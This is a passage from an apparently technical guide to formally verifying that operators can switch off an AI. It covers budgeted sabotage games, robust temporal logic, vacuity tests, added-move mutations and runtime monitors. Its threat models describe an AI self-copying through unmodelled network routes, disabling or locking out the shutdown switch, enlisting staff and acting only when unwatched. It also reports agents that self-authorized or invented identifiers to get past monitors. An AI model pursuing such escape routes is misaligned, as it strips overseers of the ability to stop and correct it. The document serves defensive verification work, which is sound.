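- The angel can also work for an attacker. Suppose the attacker is in the error state after the engineer has removed the routes to the administration module. If both budgets are 2, the engineer can't guarantee that the attacker stays out, because the angel can add a route back to the login state and then one straight to the administration module. If the angel's budget is only 1, the engineer can keep the attacker out.

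Checking a formula of either one-sided logic is PSPACE-complete, whereas checking obstruction logic takes only polynomial time. The one-sided logics are harder because changes to the graph are permanent, so the algorithm has to keep track of modified graphs. If only the demon acts, the graph can change at most as many times as it has edges. When both players act, edges can disappear and return, so play can pass through exponentially many graphs. Catta and colleagues prove that exponential memory is enough to check the full combined logic (an EXPSPACE upper bound). Checking is PSPACE-complete for the part of the logic whose operators refer only to the next step.

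### The AI as the angel

These logics can be applied to an AI that creates new transitions if its operators play the demon and the AI plays both the angel and the traveller. Catta and colleagues note that an angel may well be malevolent. The formula to check is true if the demon, with budget n, can ensure ψ against every angel with budget m and every route of the traveller.

Removals happen before additions, and the traveller moves after both. The AI can therefore add an edge and use it in the same step, before the operators can remove it. If no edge connects 10 to 11 yet and the AI's budget covers adding one, the operators cannot prevent a copy, however large their own budget is.

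A budget per step limits how fast the AI can change its situation, but not how far it can get. Suppose the direct edge to state 11, where the AI has a copy, costs 3 and the AI can spend 1 per step. The AI can still reach state 11 in two steps by going through a state where it controls a relay computer, because each edge on that route costs 1. A limit of 1 for the whole run would stop it at the relay. To rule out a copy under a per-step budget, the engineer can show that every edge from a state without a copy to a state with one costs more than the AI can spend in a single step.

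The translation loses some detail. In a concurrent game structure, the result of copy depends on whether the operators choose wait or cut in the same step. In these graphs, a new edge leads to one state, and the demon can affect the traveller's options only by removing edges. An engineer who needs both simultaneous choices and changing edges can use an ordinary game structure in which each state records which edges currently exist, but a graph with e possible edges then has up to 2ᵉ versions of every state. *Strategies in Sabotage Games* (2026) also reconstructs games on changing graphs within alternating-time logic, for a demon that removes one edge per round. *Changing the Rules of the Game* (Galimullin, Gladyshev and colleagues, 2025) studies changes to concurrent game structures and gives incorrect models as one reason to study them.

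### Grading a failure

Limits on number and cost concern the AI's moves. Another approach is to ask how badly a requirement fails once something has gone wrong. Murano, Neider and Zimmermann (2023), in *Robust Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, replace true and false with five values. For "p is always true" they are, from best to worst:

| Value | What happens to p |
|---|---|
| 1111 | always true |
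| 0111 | false at some point, but always true from some later point on |
| 0011 | true infinitely often and false infinitely often |
| 0001 | true at least once, but only finitely often |
| 0000 | never true |

The value of ⟨⟨H⟩⟩Gp is the best one H can enforce whatever the others do. If the operators can't keep the AI contained at every moment but can always restore containment for good after finitely many failures, the value is 0111 instead of "false".

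The grading also changes the meaning of "if the assumption holds, then the guarantee holds", which is ordinarily true whenever the assumption fails. In the robust version, the formula has the value 1111 if the guarantee's value is at least as high as the assumption's, and otherwise it has the guarantee's value.

Murano and colleagues use the example of utility companies that must keep a power grid stable, assuming that every consumer stays within an agreed limit. Under the ordinary reading, if one consumer exceeds the limit even once, the companies have no obligation at all. Under the robust reading, if consumers exceed their limits only finitely often, the companies must still ensure that the grid is unstable only finitely often.

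The operators assume that a closed link keeps x fixed, and they must guarantee that no copy exists. Suppose the assumption fails once and the AI starts a copy.

| What the operators can do about the copy | Assumption | Guarantee | Whole formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing, so it runs forever | 0111 | 0001 | 0001 |
| find it and delete it for good | 0111 | 0111 | 1111 |

Both cases satisfy the ordinary formula. Only the robust version shows that operators can't recover from a single breach if they have no way to delete copies. An engineer can use it to identify a missing recovery procedure.

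The extra values make the checks no harder in theory. Checking a robust ATL formula still takes polynomial time, but robust ATL doesn't allow an implication between an assumption and a guarantee on the same run. That requires robust ATL*, where formulas can combine conditions on a run freely. Checking those formulas is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time can grow doubly exponentially, as it does for ordinary ATL*. In 2023, Murano and colleagues listed an implementation as future work.

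The five values don't measure how long a failure lasts or how much damage it does. An AI that leaks private data in one step gets 0111, as does one that leaks it for a thousand steps and then stops. Murano and colleagues deliberately keep basic facts either true or false, because it is often very hard to give them meaningful degrees. If a single failure would be irreversible, only 1111 is acceptable, and the grading adds nothing to the ordinary check.

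### What an engineer still has to specify

The main objection to these methods is that they require the engineer to describe moves that nobody has listed. In a disturbance game, the engineer has to choose where the disturbance edges lead. If they could lead from every operator position to every state, a single disturbance could take play straight from "both blocks in place" to "a copy exists", and the operators could not withstand even one. Limiting the number of unlisted moves therefore helps only if there is also a limit on what each move can do, and that second limit needs the same kind of evidence as the rules about the breaker and the link. Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann left general guidelines for modeling disturbances to future work.

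Budgets require even more information, because each ordered pair of states has its own cost, and a model with ten yes-or-no variables has about a million such pairs. The angel can connect only states already in the model, so no budget covers a broken switch if no state records whether the switch works. In robust ATL, a breach of the assumption affects a verdict only if the model contains a move that causes the breach.

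Repetition is a problem more specific to AI. An AI that has found a way past a filter can use it again, perhaps with almost no effort, whereas a robot arm that has dropped one object hasn't learned how to drop the next. Construction logic represents part of this, since an added edge stays in place and the AI can reuse it at no further cost. But using the same trick from another state requires adding another edge at full cost, as does using it again after the operators have removed the first edge.

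An engineer can deal with repetition by counting discoveries instead of uses. Each state then records which blocks the AI knows how to defeat. Learning to defeat one is a disturbance, and using that knowledge is an ordinary AI move. As with the virtual moves of Halpern and Rêgo, the engineer doesn't have to describe the method, only which blocks it works against. If a flaw in one filter is also present in every identical filter, the two ways of counting give different results:

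| Protection against copying | Uses survived | Discoveries survived |
|---|---|---|
| one filter | 0 | 0 |
| two identical filters | 1 | 0 |
| three identical filters | 2 | 0 |
| a filter and a hardware key | 1 | 1 |

Restarting a filter undoes the AI's use of a flaw in it, but not the AI's discovery of that flaw. To undo the discovery, the operators have to identify the flaw and remove it.

The engineer also needs a reason to believe the limit. For a machine, maintenance records might support the claim that at most one part fails between inspections. But an AI may be searching for flaws, and how many it finds depends on its abilities and how long it runs. Even without a credible limit, the values can help an engineer choose between designs. If the AI reuses what it learns, adding a third identical filter gives no extra protection, but replacing one of two identical filters with a hardware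 key forces the AI to make a second discovery.

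## Checking what a verified guarantee is worth

A reviewer who receives a proof that people can stop an AI needs to find out how much of the real situation the proof covers. There is usually little reason to doubt the logic, since a program has checked it. Two of the reviewer's checks need only the model and a model checker, so it makes sense to do them first. The others concern the evidence for the assumptions and how anyone would notice that the model was wrong once the AI is in use.

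### Parts of the claim that make no difference

A formula can be true for a reason unrelated to what its author meant. To test for this, a program replaces part of the formula and checks the model again. If no replacement changes the result, the formula is vacuously true. Beer and colleagues developed algorithms for this test. Kupferman and Vardi's *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (2003) gave a stricter version, which checks whether every part of the formula affects its truth.

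It is often enough to replace the part with "always true" and then with "always false". *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) explains that this works when the formula is monotone in the part, meaning that making the part true in more states can change the verdict in only one direction. If both replacements give the same verdict, every other replacement gives it too.

The claim "if the assumption holds, the operators can switch the AI off" can be written as sealed → [H]off, where the proposition sealed is true if closing the network link cuts every connection from the main machine. The model needs two starting states, both like state 10, with sealed true in one and false in the other. Where sealed is false, the AI can copy itself even if the operators choose isolate.

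An "if … then" formula is automatically true when its first half is false or its second half is true, so the only informative replacements are false for [H]off and true for sealed.

| Model | Original claim | [H]off replaced by false | sealed replaced by true |
|---|---|---|---|
| both starting states, copy listed | true | false | false |
| both starting states, only work and ask listed | true | false | true |
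| only the state where sealed is false, copy listed | true | true | false |
| only the state where sealed is true, copy listed | true | false | true |

In the first model both parts matter. In the third, the assumption never holds, so the claim is vacuous.

The second model is the most interesting for a reviewer because its assumption about the link makes no difference: no listed move uses a connection. Since somebody thought the assumption was worth writing down, this suggests that a move is missing. In the fourth model, the engineer has built in the assumption, so the test can't show whether it matters. The earlier table for isolate had the same form. To test such an assumption, the engineer has to add the case where it is false.

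The PocketFlow property about an empty list of tool calls would also fail this test, because it stays true when "is on the approved list" is replaced with false. A reviewer can test the coalition the same way by replacing H with ∅. If [∅]off is still true, the AI will be off whatever the operators do, so the proof gives no evidence that their switch works. This happens at 00, where the AI is already off.

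Kupferman and Vardi's method also produces interesting witnesses, which are runs that show a formula being true non-vacuously. For the shutdown claim, a reviewer could ask for a run in which the AI tries to copy itself, the operators isolate it, and play reaches 00.

A vacuous result is worth investigating, but it may be harmless. In the second model, for instance, the operators might really have a switch that works whether or not the link is sealed. Ben-David and Kupferman note in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that users find some vacuous results highly informative and others meaningless.

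### Adding moves to see what breaks

The vacuity test changes the formula but not the model. *A theory of mutations with applications to vacuity, coverage, and fault tolerance* (Kupferman, Li and Seshia, 2008) treats the test as one kind of mutation, alongside changes to the system, which can represent faults. For a shutdown proof, the most useful change to the system is giving the AI an extra move.

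The reviewer starts from the proof that isolate works at 10, adds one move, enters that move's worst result against isolate, and runs the check again. The reviewer then removes the move and tries another.

| Added AI move | Worst result if the operators isolate | Is [H]off still true at 10? | What would rule the move out |
|---|---|---|---|
| send files through the main link | 00 | yes | – |
| keep running on a backup battery | 10 | no | the breaker removes all power |
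| send files through a second connection | 01 | no | the link is the only connection |
| get a technician to start a copy from a backup | 01 | no | staff start no copies |
| lock the operators out of their console | 10 | no | isolate doesn't depend on the console |
| disable the switch while the operators wait | 00 | yes, but perhaps not one step later | the AI cannot reach the switch |

Finding moves that break the guarantee means little, since most arbitrary moves do. The last column is useful because every move that breaks the guarantee should violate an assumption that the proof states. The console lock violates none of them. The rules about the breaker and the link describe what happens when the operators isolate the AI, but the proof also relies on the unstated assumption that they can isolate it.

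Adding each move separately can miss combinations, such as one move that defeats cut and another that defeats isolate. In *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023) search for combinations automatically. Given a system, a model of its environment and a safety requirement, they compute the largest sets of extra environment transitions under which the requirement still holds. There can be several such sets, because two transitions may each be safe alone but unsafe together. Trying every set takes exponential time. Their faster method adds all possible transitions at once and then works out which to remove so that no failure is reachable, though it still takes exponential time in the worst case.

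Their main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed several patients with overdoses. In the model, a nurse types "x" for X-rays or "e" for electrons, presses Enter, waits for the message "beam ready" and presses "b" to fire. The machine must fire X-rays only when a part called the flattener is in place. The Therac-25 passes ordinary verification against this model of the nurse, and so does its predecessor, the Therac-20, which had no such record of accidents.

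The two machines differ once the nurse can do something unlisted. Suppose the nurse types "e", presses the up arrow to go back, and types "x" instead. The Therac-25 can then fire before the flattener has rotated into place, which is the fault behind the real overdoses. The Therac-20 has a hardware interlock that blocks the beam until the flattener is in place, so the order of the keystrokes doesn't matter. Meira-Góes and colleagues changed the Therac-25's software to ignore the keyboard between "beam ready" and the end of the rotation. With their tool, they found the repaired design as robust as the Therac-20.

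Like the operators' breaker, the interlock limits what any sequence of inputs can cause. The search adds transitions using only the states and actions already in the environment model, which is a limit that matters for AI. It can find an unexpected order of keystrokes but would miss a key that nobody modelled. It also tests a fixed system, so a reviewer would first have to hold the operators' strategy fixed.

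### Who could make an assumption false

For each assumption on the list, the reviewer can now ask what evidence supports it and who could make it false. The answer to the second question determines how long the evidence stays good. A test of the breaker remains convincing until somebody rewires the machine, but staff can break a rule at any time, even if they have always followed it before.

Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, found both kinds of problem in their own system. They built a monitor for simulated AI agents that plan medical evacuations and supply convoys. One rule allowed an agent to release a casualty's record only after someone had authorized it. But the agent had the tool for granting authority, so it could authorize itself. They fixed this by recording who issued each authorization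 and ignoring those from the agent.

Another rule limited where records could go. Five tools could place a record, and three of them bypassed the check. An agent that couldn't send a record to a forbidden computer could replicate it there, or open the channel first and create the record afterwards. The researchers found each gap by a different accident, one of them a live run in which an agent happened to use the unsafe order by itself. They then wrote a test that tries a forbidden placement with each of the five tools and passes only if every attempt is refused.

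These gaps were failures of effect exclusivity, the condition that every outside effect passes through the modelled interface. The operators can run a similar test by closing the link and trying to send a file out of the main machine by every route they know. Any success would refute effect exclusivity, while failure on every route would support it only as far as their list of routes is complete.

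### What a monitor can see

Once the AI is running, a monitor can compare what happens with what the model allows. Under the two rules, isolate at 10 leads only to 00. If the main machine still draws power afterwards, the breaker rule is false. If data leaves the machine while the link is closed, the link rule is false. The monitor can detect either failure without identifying which unlisted move the AI made.

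A monitor can also refuse an action before it takes effect. In one of Kekatos and colleagues' scenarios, an agent requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo list and sends the aircraft across. Each request is acceptable on its own, but the free text of the amended list mentions ammunition, so the flight would misuse the medical emblem.

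The system uses three monitors: one for places, one for order and timing, and one for text. Each returns "satisfied", "presumably satisfied", "presumably violated" or "violated", and the system uses the worst of the three verdicts. The "presumably" verdicts come from a fixed list of suspicious words, which a paraphrase could evade. The software first applies each request to a copy of the world model and carries it out only if the verdict permits.

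In each of two military settings, the researchers ran nine attacks and nine legitimate missions, with the same results in both:

| Monitoring | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate missions refused |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 0% |
| any one monitor | 78% | 0% |
| the best pair | 33% | 0% |
| all three, refusing definite violations | 11% | 0% |
| all three, also refusing presumed violations | 0% | 0% |
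| a simpler check of each request alone | 67% | 33% |

Nine attacks are too few to establish a rate, so the researchers also generated 400 random cases per setting. The full system missed no attacks, which puts the miss rate below about 1.8% with 95% confidence. But all the cases came from seven families of scenarios that the researchers designed, so this result doesn't cover kinds of attack they hadn't thought of.

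They also measured how the monitor affected mission success. A simulated planner that didn't know the release rules attempted 400 evacuations. Without the monitor, it delivered the casualty's record every time but broke a rule in 77% of cases. With the monitor, it broke no rules and delivered the record in 85% of cases. In the 60 failed missions, no permitted facility was within reach, so refusal was the right outcome. In a small test, Llama 3.2 3B was given input containing hidden malicious instructions. It reached a forbidden state in 6 of 12 runs without the monitor and in none of 12 with it.

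Kekatos and colleagues say their monitor misses actions that bypass the interface, changes in the world that it doesn't observe, and authorizations whose issuer it can't identify. Ability claims add another difficulty, because a monitor observes only the moves that agents make. While the operators wait at 10, the log doesn't show whether isolate would work. If the AI has disabled the switch, the operators may find out only when they need it. Only a drill tests this directly, and its result can go out of date.

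### Revising the model

Suppose that the operators isolate the AI in a drill and then find a copy running on another computer. Play has gone from 10 to 01, which the model excluded. An investigation shows that the copy left through a maintenance network that the cable inspection had missed. The engineer can then revise the model in this order:

1. Withdraw every claim that relies on the failed rule. [H]off at 10 goes. The claim that the operators can stop the main machine stays, because it needs only the breaker.
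2. Add the effect in every state where the AI could use the route. The new entry should allow any program to start a copy through the maintenance network, since the program in the drill won't be the only one that can.
3. Look for other conclusions that came from the same evidence. An inspection that missed one network may have missed another.
4. Change the real system, for example by making isolate close the maintenance network too, and gather new evidence that it does.
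5. Repeat all the checks, including the vacuity test and the added moves.

The last step should include cases the system is supposed to permit. Kekatos and colleagues found that two of their tools looked up the same authorization under different names. None of their hand-written attacks revealed this mismatch, but the generated cases did, because the monitor blocked all 33 legitimate missions that opened an authorized channel.

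If the operators find the copy but not its route, the engineer can't restrict the new effect to one network. Until someone finds the route, the model has to let x change at any step, and the operators have no guarantee against copies.

### How far current practice goes

Few people have tried to verify claims like [H]off for real AI agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behavior in agents built on language models. Two of the verification studies concern several agents, and both merge everything into one machine and check its runs instead of using ATL. A repeat of the literature search found 11 relevant papers that the review had missed.

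The systems that researchers have verified are also small. They handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a software task can take more than 100 and a long research task more than 500. One tool checks workflows with up to 5,000 steps in under a second. It detected violations of a policy on human approval in 55% of 18 workflows. But the tool needs the whole workflow in advance, and most agents choose each action as they go. Runtime monitors can follow such agents, but their guarantees extend only one or a few actions ahead.

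Errors can enter before verification starts, when someone turns a requirement into a formula. When GPT-4o translated descriptions into a formal planning language on one benchmark, 96.1% of its output was grammatically valid but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best fine-tuned model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models probably do better. A reviewer should still compare the formula with the requirement, because the vacuity test and the added moves can't detect a well-formed formula that expresses the wrong requirement.

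Blocking bad actions doesn't ensure good results either. In one study that Dantas and colleagues discuss, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions by two open-weight models, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one route, the agents invented user identifiers to try another. The evacuation planner did much better, reaching a permitted delivery in 80.5% of the missions where the monitor refused something. But it was a fixed program, written to read the reason for each refusal and try the next option.

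Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as "very low", their lowest grade, for seven of the field's nine main claims. Most of those claims rest on a single study.

### Why a low failure rate is weak support

A reviewer may also receive test results, for example that the AI broke a rule in one step out of 1,000. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a long research task of 500 steps is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.39.

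A test without failures may not rule out the same rate. If the monitored evacuation planner broke a rule in one mission out of 1,000, it would still have passed all 400 missions with probability 0.999⁴⁰⁰, about 0.67.

Failures at different steps may not be independent. If each step fails with probability exactly 0.001, the chance of at least one failure in 500 steps can range from 0.001, if all the steps fail together, to 0.5, if no run contains more than one failure.

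If an AI chooses when to act, the independence assumption fails and the measured rate becomes unreliable. Suppose the AI copies itself only when nobody is watching the link, and the link was unwatched in one test step out of 1,000. The measured rate is 0.001, but on a weekend when nobody is on duty, the chance of a copy is close to 1. More tests under the old conditions would only measure the 0.001 more precisely.

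Failure rates are better evidence about a breaker than about the AI, because a breaker doesn't choose when to fail. For the AI's own moves, the ability claim is safer because it doesn't depend on how often the AI makes them.

### A model statement of the guarantee

For the running example, a guarantee that a reviewer could check might read:

> At state 10, where the AI runs on the main machine and no copy runs elsewhere, the operators can switch the AI off in one step by choosing isolate, so [H]off is true. "Off" means state 00, where neither the AI on the main machine nor a copy is running. The other two states are 01, where only a copy runs, and 11, where both run. The model records nothing else, such as whether private data has leaked. Isolate cuts the main machine's power and closes its network link together, and the step begins when both have taken effect. During the step, the AI may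 run any program, send any message and take any number of actions, including ones that nobody has listed. The model assumes that after isolate the AI is not running on the main machine, and that a copy can start or stop running elsewhere only while the link is open. The guarantee does not mean that the operators will choose isolate, that they can stop a copy at 01 or 11, or that they will still be able to switch the AI off after a step with the link open. It depends on the assumptions below, and the operators will withdraw it if any of them fails.

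| Assumption | Evidence | Who could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The breaker removes all power from the main machine. | voltage measurements after a cut | anyone who installs a backup supply |
| The closed link leaves no other connection. | cable inspection; failed attempts to send a file by every known route | staff who add equipment; the AI, if it can switch on a wireless device |
| Nobody starts a copy from a backup while the link is closed. | locked storage and access logs | staff, perhaps at the AI's request |
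| The operators can always carry out isolate. | a hard-wired switch and regular drills | the AI, if software it can reach controls the switch |
| No copy exists when isolate takes effect. | records of when the link was open and what crossed it | the AI, in any step with the link open |
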